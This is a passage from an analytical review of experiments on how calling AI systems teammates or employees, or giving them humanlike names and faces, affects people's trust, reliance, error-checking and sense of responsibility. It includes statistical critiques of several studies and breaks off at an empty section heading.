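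The label "AI" therefore reduced trust in a teammate on the fitness app and increased it somewhat in chess and engineering. The experiments differ in many ways. For example, Zhang and colleagues recorded what people accepted, while Georganta and Ulfert relied mainly on questionnaires. The tasks probably matter too. Most people know that computers play chess better than humans, so they have reason to expect good advice from a chess partner labelled as an AI. Computers have no such reputation for deciding how often an app should remind pensioners to go for a walk. Georganta and Ulfert cite evidence that people prefer humans for work that seems to need human skills.

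### Why the label helped in one experiment and not in others

Unlike the less favourable experiments, the one with 778 people had participants work with the AI. A person who thinks of a language model as a teammate writes to it more warmly. The model may reply in kind, and the person then rates a conversation that the label has already changed. This can't happen in a written scenario, where the AI doesn't reply. The same process may have worked in reverse for the students who played an AI on the fitness app.

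Using a system can also weaken the beliefs that a label creates, as happened after eight questions with the fictitious model Theta. But Theta's answers were fixed in advance, so it could not respond to a friendlier user. Separating the two effects would require giving the same label to people who only read about an AI and to people who also work with it, which none of these experiments did.

Worry about jobs could account for part of the disagreement. Participants in the two earlier studies were considering an AI joining them at work, where a capable "teammate" might take over some of their duties. People doing an online task with a language model have little reason to fear that it will replace them. On this account, the word "teammate" raises both trust and anxiety, but the anxiety shows only when people's jobs are at risk. The evidence for this is incomplete, because Harris-Watson's students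 had no job at stake and were still less keen on an AI teammate than on an AI tool.

Some of the disagreement may come from treating trust and acceptance as the same thing. A clerk can believe that Sam is competent and honest and still not want Sam in the branch. In the earlier studies, the small advantage for "tool" was in job security and adoption, while the clearest gains for "teammate" in the live experiment were in trust and tone, so both results could hold for the same AI.

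Experience with AI limits how much a label can change people's views. In the live experiment, Flathmann and colleagues found that people's earlier dealings with AI still predicted how they saw their AI teammate. Among the 150 people in Hoffmann's study, those with more experience were slightly more inclined to see the AI as a tool (a correlation of .21), but they trusted it no more or less. The label may therefore have weaker effects on daily users, at least on how they see the AI's role. People's past experience also depends on when a study was run. Participants in the fitness-app experiments will have known mostly clumsy chatbots, so "teammate" may have seemed less fitting to them than to someone who had just worked through a task with a modern language model.

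The word also has to fit what the system does. Flathmann's participants and the model depended on each other, so the participants could see for themselves that "teammate" fit. In the desert-survival experiment of 1996, students felt part of a team because of the shared evaluation, not the name "blue team". Hoffmann and colleagues cite a more recent finding by Tokadlı and Dorneich that people thought an AI was more like a teammate when it gave cues about its actions within the work environment than when it ran separately on a screen. A bank that calls its screening program Sam but shows clerks only a red or green light beside each payment shouldn't expect the name to have much effect.

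A label that raises trust at first may not keep it high. *AI-teaming*, a review by Schmutz, Outland, Georganta, Ulfert and colleagues, concludes that adding an AI teammate often reduces trust, and that trust in AI tends to decline over time because people overestimate its abilities at the start. The live chats on the fitness app lasted about an hour, which is too short to show such a decline. If "teammate" raises expectations along with trust, the clerks who were most impressed by Sam in the first week may lose the most trust by the sixth month.

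## Do people who report more trust also rely more?

Most of the labelling experiments measured what people said about a machine, but the bank needs to know what the clerks do with Sam's recommendations. If clerks who report more trust also follow the program more, a rise in trust ratings is a useful early sign of a change in behaviour. If they don't, ratings could rise without any change in the clerks' decisions. Researchers have been measuring this link for more than thirty years, mostly with systems that weren't presented as teammates.

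### Aviators with four jobs at once

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) observed 17 Army aviators in a computer simulation at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory for *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. Each aviator had to track a target, manage resources, handle communications and monitor the system at the same time. Automation could take over any of these tasks. The aviators could switch it on unprompted, which the researchers called delegation, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dipped. The software logged how long they left the automation on. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with 70% reliable automation and two with 90% reliable automation.

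Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general trust in automation, and after each trial they rated their trust in the system they had just used on a 12-item checklist. Those who trusted automation more in general also trusted this system more (p = .047). But neither kind of trust predicted how long they left the automation on (all p above .48), how often they delegated a job, or whether they accepted a prompt.

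Their behaviour depended more on the type of task and their workload. They delegated resource management in 59 of the 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. The aviators' own workload ratings averaged about 21 when they accepted a prompt and 16 when they ignored one. They used the 70% reliable automation about as much as the 90% reliable version, so their use was not well matched to its quality either. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both versions may have seemed good enough to people with so much else to do.

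With only 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach nearly .5 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. Its evidence that task and workload matter is stronger than its evidence that trust doesn't.

### Students steering ships

A larger pair of experiments did find a link between trust and reliance. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had psychology students use advice from an aid called Caskade to steer a simulated ship clear of collisions. In each of 40 scenarios, Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. At the end, the students rated their trust in it on a ten-point scale.

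Among the 72 students in the first experiment, the correlation between trust and the share of recommendations they followed was .45, so trust accounted for about 20% (.45 squared) of the variation in compliance. In the second experiment, with 56 students and a less accurate Caskade, the correlation was .59 for students who saw the aid's confidence level for each recommendation and .67 for those who did not.

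Pharmer and colleagues call these correlations relatively low. They are substantial by the usual standards of psychology, and seem low mainly if one assumes, as is common, that trust and compliance are interchangeable. Part of the correlation may also come from compliance affecting trust. The students saw a score after every scenario and rated Caskade only at the end, so students who had followed it and scored well had good reason to report trusting it.

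Other studies have usually found weaker links. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected correlations between trust ratings and the use of automation from published experiments. They averaged .15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in use. They ranged from −.23 to .71, and the highest came from a group of six people. Patton's table also includes the .45 from the first Caskade experiment, which had already appeared in a shorter paper, so the review is not fully independent of that experiment.

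Trust and use may diverge because different things affect them. Pharmer and colleagues point out that a heavy workload can make people comply more without trusting more, and that people can lose trust in a less reliable aid but keep following it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use.

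Trust ratings can also rise when behaviour barely changes. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people who received an explanation of how an aid worked rated their trust at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for people without one. The first group agreed with the aid 88% of the time and the second 86%, a difference well within chance. This experiment is closer to a labelling study than the others are, because the researchers changed how they presented an aid and then measured both trust and behaviour.

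People can also rely heavily on something they say they distrust. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI made things up, reasoned shallowly and was weak at mathematics, but they relied on it more than on human experts, whom they trusted more. The researchers attribute this to social barriers to asking a person for help. If so, an AI that seems easy to approach could attract users who don't trust it.

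### Correlations near 0.9

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) seems to contradict all this. In its experiments, 60 laypeople answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, all with help from a simulated AI. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and then made a final decision. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

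The researchers tested whether each rating predicted what the person did on the next problem, looking only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Across the three settings (two versions of the science task and one of the diagnosis task), the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between .80 and .95, and the correlation between trust and overreliance was between .50 and .78. Asking for the ratings did not seem to affect the results, since a comparison group that gave none switched about as often (49.9% against 48.6%).

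These correlations are so high partly because the researchers calculated them from averages. They pooled all the decisions in a setting, grouped them by trust rating, and calculated the share of switches at each rating. They then correlated the ratings with those shares, giving more weight to ratings with more decisions. Each correlation is therefore based on at most eleven averages, which combine hundreds of separate decisions.

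An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the bank's clerks disagree with the program on 50 payments, and each clerk has just rated their trust in it.

| Trust rating | Disagreements | Switches to the program's answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 8 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 70% |

Counting each switch as 1 and each refusal as 0, the correlation between trust and switching across the 50 decisions is .25. Across the five shares in the last column it is .90. Both figures come from the same formula:

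correlation = slope × (spread of trust ratings ÷ spread of outcomes)

The slope is the same in both cases, with each extra point of trust going with 4.5 percentage points more switching, and so is the standard deviation of the trust ratings, at 2.83. Single decisions are all or nothing, so their standard deviation is .50, while the five shares lie between 30% and 70% and have a standard deviation of .14. The correlation is the slope times the standard deviation of trust, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, so it is larger for the shares. *A misadventure of the correlation coefficient* shows the same effect with simulated data, in which averaging within intervals greatly raised the correlation and left the slope almost unchanged.

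Despite the correlation of .90, the manager could not use the ratings to predict reliably what a clerk will do. The best guess from these ratings is that clerks switch at 8 or above and refuse at 6 or below, which is right for 31 of the 50 payments, compared with about 25 for a coin toss.

The grouped correlation is still legitimate. It shows that the average rate of switching rises steadily with trust, while the ungrouped correlation shows how well trust predicts a single decision. Srinivasan and Thomason also report rates that grouping does not inflate. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. If each comparison included equal numbers of decisions at each trust level, these gaps would correspond to correlations of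 about .24 and .28 across single decisions, much closer to Patton's average than to .95.

Even so, accepting three times as many misdiagnoses would matter a great deal to patients, so a difference can be important even when the correlation is weak.

In the Caskade study, Pharmer and colleagues compared people who each gave one trust rating at the end. Srinivasan and Thomason collected ratings throughout their experiment, so their data include the same person at more and less trusting moments. But they pooled everyone, and a person who rarely trusted the AI contributed most of their decisions to the low trust levels. Their correlations therefore mix differences between people with changes within a person. They also did not assign trust at random. Several recent errors by the AI will lower both a person's next rating and their willingness to switch, even if the rating itself has no influence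 on the decision.

### Different studies under the same team label

Combining whole studies causes another pooling problem, because studies that use the same team terms can differ in how many people took part. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers on human–AI teaming and related collaboration in full to see who worked with whom. In 27 of them, one person worked with an AI, and in 23, several people worked together as peers with an AI involved. Of the 23 papers with several people, 20 described their outcomes in terms such as teamwork, coordination or team performance, as did 14 of the 27 with one person. About four in ten of these 34 papers therefore had only one human in the "team".

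Shi and colleagues contrast two studies. In one, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with AI support. In the other, doctors and nurses worked with an AI agent in simulated four-person intensive-care teams. Both are relevant to human–AI teaming, but researchers observed clinicians coordinating with one another only in the intensive-care study. Reviewers who averaged the two could conclude that AI improves clinical teamwork, even though half their evidence was about individuals taking advice.

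Different kinds of trust are especially easy to confuse. In a study of one person and an AI, trust usually means trust in the AI. In a larger group, it may mean trust in the AI, the other people, the human-AI team or the organisation that installed the system. Who sees the AI's output also matters, since a clerk may follow a recommendation because colleagues have already accepted it. Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the output.

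The counts describe these 86 papers and not the whole field, because Shi and colleagues chose the papers to cover a wide range of arrangements. They also assigned the team terms by a keyword rule, which cannot distinguish outcomes a paper measured from those it only mentioned. The arrangements were difficult to classify, and before the lead researcher settled the disputes, one pair of coders agreed on 9 of 16 papers and another on 7 of 15. The exact proportions are therefore uncertain, but the reason for keeping the two kinds of study apart does not depend on them.

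This limits how far the evidence on labels applies to the bank. Each of the 778 people in the live experiment worked alone with a language model, as did the viewers of the companion video who answered questions with Theta. The results concern one clerk working with Sam, and don't show whether introducing Sam as a "teammate" would change how much the clerks trust or consult one another. The fitness-app experiments included both arrangements, with different results, so an average would describe neither.

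### What a trust rating can show about a label

Suppose that calling a system a teammate raises trust by a seventh of a standard deviation, roughly the smallest difference that would have been significant in the live experiment. Suppose too that the label affects reliance only through trust, and that the correlation between them exists because trust causes reliance. Then:

expected change in reliance = change in trust × correlation between trust and reliance

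Reliance would rise by about .02 standard deviations with Patton's average of .15, and by about .06 with the .45 from the first Caskade experiment. An experiment would need about 4,000 people in each group to reliably detect even the larger change. A study that finds higher trust but no change in behaviour may therefore be too small to detect one.

The kind of trust matters too. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on warmth in conversational AI, only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance once the researchers controlled for participants' earlier views. In every version of the experiment, between 38% and 44% of participants changed their decision after talking to the AI. Calling an AI a "teammate" can also increase people's sense that it cares, as it did among Harris-Watson's students. If the result from *Personalized to Persuade* holds more generally, that kind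 of trust may do little to make people follow the AI's advice.

But the calculation could also be too low, because a label may change behaviour without changing trust. A busy clerk might leave more payments to Sam because they now seem to be Sam's job, without changing their rating of the program. Ratings can show whether the introduction changed how the clerks feel about the program, and whether they think it is competent. To find out whether they now let more of its mistakes through, the bank would have to include payments whose correct answer it already knows and compare how clerks in the two branches handle them.

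## Do people check work less carefully when an AI "colleague" produced it?

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, planted errors in business documents and gave the same documents to hundreds of managers. They varied only what they told the managers about who had drafted them.

Wiles and colleagues recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives who worked in human resources or finance. In an opening survey, participants described how their organisations used AI and checked a short document, which gave a baseline for how well each of them found errors. About a week later, 857 came back for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check and analysed the other 813.

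Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. One group (261 people) read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another (274) read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The rest (278) read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee in the same position.

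### What the managers caught

Wiles and colleagues scored each review on two things. Recall is the share of planted errors that a manager flagged, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that were real errors. A manager who flags every line has perfect recall and terrible precision, so the main score, called F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The managers also said whether they wanted someone else to review the documents before sign-off, and divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI system.

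Across all participants, calling the drafter an AI employee instead of an AI tool made no significant difference to any main outcome. The F1 score estimate is precise enough to rule out an average drop of more than about 4 points on a 100-point scale. But Wiles and colleagues found different results among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart, as 23% of managers in the opening survey said theirs did.

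| Outcome (out of 100) | Average with "AI tool" | Effect of "AI employee", all managers | Effect where no AI agent is on the chart | Effect where AI agents are on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 48 | −0.3 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Planted errors caught | 41 | −0.3 | +1.5 | −7.1 |
| Asked for another review, at a risk | 46 | +2.2 | −3.1 | +22 |
| Responsibility kept by the manager | 59 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
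| Responsibility given to the AI | 14 | +3.1 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

The averages in the table cover all managers who read about a tool. In organisations with AI agents on the org chart, the tool group had a lower F1 score, 44, so a fall of 7 points is a loss of about 16%. That group caught 37% of the planted errors, so the proportional loss in errors caught is about 19%.

These figures come from the March 2026 draft, which Wiles and colleagues have since revised. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, an article on the July 2026 version, gives the same 16% loss for the same group of managers. Heil (2026), in a blog post also titled *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, describes a later version in which the loss is 17% and the figures for extra reviews and responsibility are unchanged.

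### How far to trust the subgroup

The result depends on a small part of the sample. If 23% of the 813 managers worked where AI agents were on the org chart, that is about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. The F1 comparison has even fewer, because 100 of the 813 had no score. The reported difference is 7 points, but judging by the spread of scores in the whole sample, a direct comparison of two groups that small would need about 8 points to reach statistical significance.

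Wiles and colleagues got a firmer result by using the whole sample in one regression to test whether the label's effect differs between the two kinds of organisation. The effect on the F1 score differed by 8.4 points (p ≈ .03). The evidence of a difference was stronger for requests for another review (25 points, p ≈ .004) and weaker for the manager's own share of responsibility (9.8 points, p ≈ .06).

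The regression gets its precision from assuming that working where AI agents are on the organisation chart makes the same difference to managers who read about a tool as to managers who read about a human employee. The published averages suggest that it doesn't. For example, the regression implies that in those organisations the tool group would keep about 55 points of responsibility for themselves and the ALEX-3 group about 46, a gap of 9. The tool group actually kept 51, so the direct gap is about 5. The same rough calculation gives about 5 points instead of 7 for the F1 score, and 19 instead of 22 for extra reviews. The direction is the same each time, but the effects on checking and responsibility look smaller and less certain than the headline figures.

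The March draft also tests whether the label's effect depends on the organisation chart for 24 measures, from errors caught to willingness to coach the drafter. Four of the 24 tests pass the usual 5% threshold, when chance alone would produce about one. Those four overlap heavily, since recall is part of the F1 score and another of the four is calculated from recall and the request for review. The result for the request for review would remain significant after a correction for the five broad kinds of outcome the researchers planned to measure, but the result for the F1 score would not.

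Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the trial in January 2026, before it began. The public entry lists the three labels, a target of about 260 people for each, and five families of outcomes: error detection, escalation, confidence in signing off, preferences about how firms govern AI, and attitudes to adopting it. It also lists the characteristics used to balance the groups: the manager's field, how often they reviewed other people's work, and whether they used AI daily. That list doesn't include whether AI agents were on the organisation chart. The detailed analysis plan is not public, and Heil writes that the split by organisation chart was not the primary one the researchers had registered.

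The result is more credible because managers reported whether AI agents were on their organisation chart before they read about any tool or employee, so the label could not have influenced their answers. The split would also be expected if people act on the idea of an AI employee only where their organisation has made it official. People elsewhere may treat "AI employee" as a figure of speech.

However, organisations were not randomly assigned to put AI on the chart. Those that did were larger (31% had more than 10,000 staff, against 17% of the others) and more often in technology, and the managers who responded from them were less senior. Their leaders were about twice as likely to present AI as a teammate (51% against 24%), but also more likely to present it as a tool (76% against 56%). Wiles and colleagues concluded that daily AI use, working in technology and firm size could not explain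 the pattern, but they did not check seniority. They also found that responsibility shifted from manager to AI in firms with up to 1,000 staff (about 6 points each way) but not in bigger ones, even though bigger firms are more likely to have AI agents on the chart.

### What the human employee adds

Managers might check any subordinate's draft more lightly than their own, in which case the effect would have little to do with AI. The study included a human, Alex, to test this. Where organisations had AI agents on their charts, managers reviewing Alex's drafts scored about 5 points higher than the tool group and asked for fewer extra reviews, the opposite of what happened with ALEX-3. So the word "employee" alone does not seem to make managers careless.

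Wiles and colleagues also reported that the result held when they repeated their analysis with the human group as the baseline. This is not additional evidence, because it is the same regression with a different reference group, and the key estimates are identical to the last decimal place.

The wording of the descriptions also weakens the comparison. Managers read that Alex was a recent hire from another company, which is a reason to check the work closely. They read that ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and that they had only recently started using the AI tool. A manager might sensibly check a new tool more carefully than a system that has been in place for six months, whatever either one is called. The tool description also said that managers had used the tool to draft the documents, which made the drafts their own work, while ALEX-3's drafts were somebody else's. The experiment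 therefore compares two whole descriptions. It is informative about what happens when a firm installs an AI as an employee, with a name, a start date and a reporting line, but it can't show that the name or the word "employee" caused the difference in checking.

### From sixty managers to everyone

Much of the business writing about this finding doesn't mention that it came from a subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a short summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article, cites a study of more than 1,200 managers in which those who read about an AI employee identified 18% fewer errors. The 1,200 answered the opening survey, but the drop occurred only among the sixty or so people who both worked where AI agents were on the organization chart and read about the AI employee, ALEX-3. Over the full sample, there was no drop in the number of errors identified.

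Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who include the researchers themselves, make an equally general claim in a summary, writing that the randomised experiment showed that humanising AI can "erode professional identity and trust". In the March draft, the link with identity and trust comes from the opening survey, where managers whose leaders spoke of AI as a teammate tended to report more doubt about their professional identity and less trust in how the organisation would use AI. That is a correlation, and firms that talk about AI teammates may differ in other ways, such as how many jobs they have cut. The experiment found no effect on managers' worries about job security.

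Fortune (2026) reported that Matthew Kropp, a BCG researcher on the project, thought employees working with humanlike AI were in effect becoming lazier. Other accounts are more careful. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, written for an MIT research initiative, Krass reports that the overall differences were insignificant and that the effect appeared among managers whose organisations already had AI employees. HCAMag's article makes much the same points.

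### Asking for another pair of eyes

The rise in requests for another review is the strongest of the results, and it is not obviously bad. When there was no penalty for asking, nearly every manager asked (98% of the tool group). Wiles and colleagues then gave managers who requested a review three extra reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and took away three if they had caught more than half. Managers who declined kept what they had. Since the average manager caught about 41%, asking was usually the better choice.

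By that rule, the ALEX-3 group in organisations that list AI on their organisation chart chose better than the tool group. Their reviews were worse, but they matched their request to their own performance about 17 percentage points more often, as if more of them knew how well they had done.

Whether the extra reviews would make up for the weaker checking depends on the reviewer who comes next, whom the experiment did not include. Suppose a manager catches a share *c* of the errors and asks for a second review with probability *r*, and the second reviewer catches a share *s* of whatever is left. Then:

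share of errors caught = *c* + *r* × (1 − *c*) × *s*

In these organisations, managers with the tool label caught 37% of errors, and half of them asked for a second review. Managers with the ALEX-3 label caught about 30%, and 72% of them asked for one. If the second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors, about 49% of errors are caught in total under either label, but the ALEX-3 label leads to 22 more reviews per hundred managers.

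This sum probably overstates how much the second reviewer would catch. Errors that one person misses tend to be hard for the next person to spot too, and a reviewer may skim a document already marked as reviewed. If the second reviewer of ALEX-3's work catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total falls to 45%. In the version Heil describes, Wiles and colleagues call the pattern a "hot potato" effect and point out that asking for a review leaves a record that the manager did not sign off alone.

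### Loafing or trust?

A manager may check an AI colleague's work less carefully because they overtrust it and expect the work to be good. The remedy would be to show them the error rate. But the manager may instead check less because the job no longer feels like theirs, in which case knowing the error rate might not make them check more carefully.

Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort when responsibility for a result is shared. Psychologists named it in the 1970s, after experiments in which people each made less noise clapping or shouting when they believed they were in a group than when they were alone. It tends to shrink when others can see what each person contributed. A bank clerk who uses a screening tool may feel solely responsible for catching fraud. If the tool is presented as a colleague named Sam who has already gone through the payments, it is easier for the clerk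 to assume that they have been checked carefully.

The ALEX-3 results fit loafing better than overtrust. A manager who thought the drafts were excellent would have little reason to pay for a second opinion, and managers' confidence in signing off did not differ detectably between the labels.

Wiles gave HCAMag a similar explanation for the managers' behaviour. "It's not that they necessarily think it's so good," she said; their attitude is that "it's already not my job". A manager quoted by Krass described the same habit at their firm, where people faced with an error ask why Kevin, the firm's AI agent, made a mistake.

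But the experiment can't show that managers checked less carefully because they felt less responsible. They divided up the responsibility after they had finished, and someone who knows they did a poor review has a motive to spread the blame. They may also have requested extra review because their own was poor, not because they wanted to pass the job on. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to change how accountable people are while keeping the label the same.

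The data deposit for *The Teammate Trap* (Nosratabadi, 2026) describes two experiments with 400 people each. In one, participants screened venture-capital investments with an AI presented as either an analytical tool or a collaborative teammate. This experiment tested whether the teammate label increased loafing, whether perceived agency explained any increase, and whether the effect depended on how subjective the task was. The other used a content moderation task and combined each label with low or high accountability, giving four groups of about 100.

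The project's full title states that humanlike framing induces social loafing, but the deposit's description gives no effect sizes, so readers can't yet give the finding much weight. The experiment is also small for testing whether accountability changes the label's effect. With 400 people, it can reliably detect a label effect of about 0.28 standard deviations, but accountability would have to change that effect by about 0.56 to be detected as reliably. If the label's effect were 0.3 and accountability removed it completely, the experiment would have only about a one-in-three chance of showing this.

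### When people take more of the blame

Other experiments suggest that working with an AI makes people feel more responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four vignette studies in which a human employee processes bank loans with either an AI or another person. The team makes a mistake, such as turning down applicants in a discriminatory way, and readers aren't told which member caused it. They rated the human employee's responsibility from 0 to 100, in some versions imagining themselves as that employee and in others judging someone else.

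| Study | People | Whose responsibility | With an AI partner | With a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | One's own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Someone else's | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | | Someone else's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | One's own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 601 in both versions | Someone else's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | | One's own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

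In all six comparisons, the human was rated more responsible when working with an AI, by 7 to 14 points. People rated themselves as less responsible than others, but in the fourth study the AI partner raised the rating by about 10 points in both cases. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, but they have made the data public, and the agreement across four samples makes a chance result unlikely.

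They attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, arguing that readers saw the AI as following instructions within limits set by others and so looked to the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. Perceived autonomy statistically accounted for the effect in the study that measured it, but ratings of the AI's mind did not in the study that measured those.

This contradicts the ALEX-3 result less than it seems to, because the two studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while Wiles and colleagues mainly compared an AI employee with an AI tool. People could take the most responsibility for a tool's work, somewhat less for an AI employee's and the least for a human's. The managers' answers in the whole sample fall in that order, at 59, 58 and 56 points, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

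The two sets of results conflict where AI agents were on the organisation chart. There, managers kept about 6 points less responsibility with ALEX-3 than with the human Alex. In the other organisations they kept about 4 points more, which is the direction Nyilasy and colleagues would predict, though chance could explain it. The autonomy explanation is consistent with this pattern. If people take the blame because they see the AI as a constrained instrument, giving it a job title, direct access to data and authority to act would weaken that reason. None of these experiments both varied an AI's official standing and measured its perceived autonomy, so the explanation is still a guess.

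The questions also differ in timing. Readers of the loan stories judged a mistake that had already come to light and that they could not have prevented. A manager reviewing a budget has 20 minutes to look for mistakes that may not be there. A clerk could feel terrible about a fraud that Sam missed and still have only glanced at the payment the day before.

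## Do humanlike names, voices and looks raise reliance?

ALEX-3 was introduced to the managers with a name, a job history and a place on the organisation chart. Companies that want a system to seem like a colleague often give it only a first name, a photograph or a friendly tone. Anthropomorphic cues like these could make people like a system more, say they trust it more, or follow its advice more often. A name and a face might make the bank's clerks more comfortable with the fraud program without changing what they do with its recommendations.

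### Liking, trust and behaviour in the meta-analyses

The best evidence is that humanlike design makes people like robots more. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies with around 6,000 participants and found a medium-sized positive effect of humanlike design overall. Most of the studies measured how people perceived the robots, and the benefit did not extend to task performance. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs) pooled 49 studies in which 3,556 people rated robots. People liked robots more as they went from slightly to moderately humanlike. The "uncanny valley" is the idea that liking collapses when a robot looks almost human, but too few studies used robots that realistic to test it.

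An older meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues, covering 25 studies of systems with humanlike faces, analysed people's opinions and behaviour separately. According to Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, adding a face accounted for about 2% of the variation both in what people reported, such as liking and trust, and in their behaviour, such as task performance. Each effect is a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations between people with and without the face. Making the face more realistic had a smaller effect on what people reported and none on their behaviour.

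The results of later experiments are just as mixed. Younger users trusted a medical app more when it showed a photograph of a young female doctor, but older users did not. People trusted a car more when it had a name, a gender and a human voice. But humanlike features did not change how people used a simulated bomb-disposal robot, a drone that looked for potholes or an industrial robot. In an investment game, players preferred partners with more realistic faces but did not entrust them with more money. Carter and colleagues conclude that the effects are inconsistent, often small and usually limited to what people say.

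An experiment by Natarajan and Gombolay, cited in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), found that anthropomorphism was among the strongest predictors of both trust in robots and compliance with them. *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (2021), a meta-analysis of service robots, found that the effect of anthropomorphism on customers' intention to use a robot depended on the robot's gender and the kind of service. *Bridging the trust gap*, which pooled studies of chatbots, found a stronger link between humanlikeness and trust in Eastern cultures than in Western ones.

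Humanlike names, voices and looks may add little trust. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis of 146 studies, found that people rated artificial agents as less competent and likeable than humans but trusted them about as much. If people trust actual humans no more than machines on average, giving a machine a person's photograph probably won't raise trust much.

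### Maya, ZAX-D2 and David

Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, tested whether a name and a face change how often people agree with an adviser. Participants in the United States and Britain acted as recruiters and decided whether to interview each of 15 job candidates, the first five for practice. They saw each candidate's grades, work experience and estimated probability of success, which came from a model that was right 83% of the time. Some participants got the estimate from Maya, who had a woman's photograph and the pronoun "she". Others got it from ZAX-D2, an "it" with a picture of a humanoid robot, or from a plain "AI" with no picture.

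Among all 749 participants in the analysis, the adviser's identity made no reliable difference (p = .226), although Sánchez Olszewski had expected people to follow Maya more. Among the 360 who passed both attention checks, people agreed with Maya about 4 percentage points less often than with the plain "AI". This difference is significant at the 10% threshold used in the paper (p = .099), but not at the usual 5%. The two groups may also no longer have been comparable, since 51% of Maya's participants passed both checks, compared with 45% of the plain AI's. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a name and a face increase agreement, and only weak evidence that they reduce it.

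Sánchez Olszewski did not ask participants whether Maya seemed more human than the others. A photograph and a pronoun above a percentage may not have been enough to make her seem so. He also points out that the medical app showed someone dressed as a doctor, whereas nothing in Maya's photograph suggested that she knew about hiring.

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, consult a chatbot about investing their savings, and asked them how human it seemed. The chatbot had a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, was called David or given a bot number, and wrote in a friendly or an impersonal style. Each person saw one of the eight versions.

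The cues barely changed how human the chatbot seemed. On a seven-point scale, friendly writing raised the average from 3.71 to 4.00 and the photograph raised it from 3.75 to 3.95. The name made no difference (3.85 without it and 3.86 with it). None of the cues detectably changed trust in the chatbot's competence or the feeling that it cared. But people who found the chatbot more human also tended to trust its competence more (a correlation of .39) and to feel more strongly that it cared (.59).

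Reani and colleagues think the cues affect trust indirectly, by changing how human the chatbot seems. Their own figures show how small such an effect would be. Friendly writing raised perceived humanlikeness by about 0.18 standard deviations. Even if the whole correlation with trust were causal, then:

expected rise in trust in its care = 0.18 × .59 ≈ 0.1 standard deviations

Trust in the chatbot's competence would rise by about 0.07. An experiment with 1,256 people would miss an effect of that size more than half the time. Friendly writing could therefore raise trust slightly without the experiment detecting it, but a large gain is unlikely. People's general liking for chatbots probably also explains some of the correlation.

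Participants then rated how risky it would be to follow the chatbot's investment recommendation. Reani and colleagues found that participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike trusted its competence more, and those who trusted its competence more saw less risk. But at the same level of trust, participants who saw it as more humanlike saw more risk, and this link was stronger among people who said they knew more about finance. Overall, each extra point of perceived humanlikeness was associated with about 0.05 points less perceived risk among people with little financial knowledge and about 0.10 points more among people with a lot. If the pattern is causal, a humanlike adviser slightly reassures the customers who are least able to spot bad advice. Participants did not have to invest any money, so the experiment does not show whether they would have followed the recommendation.

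### A robot's advice on whether to kill

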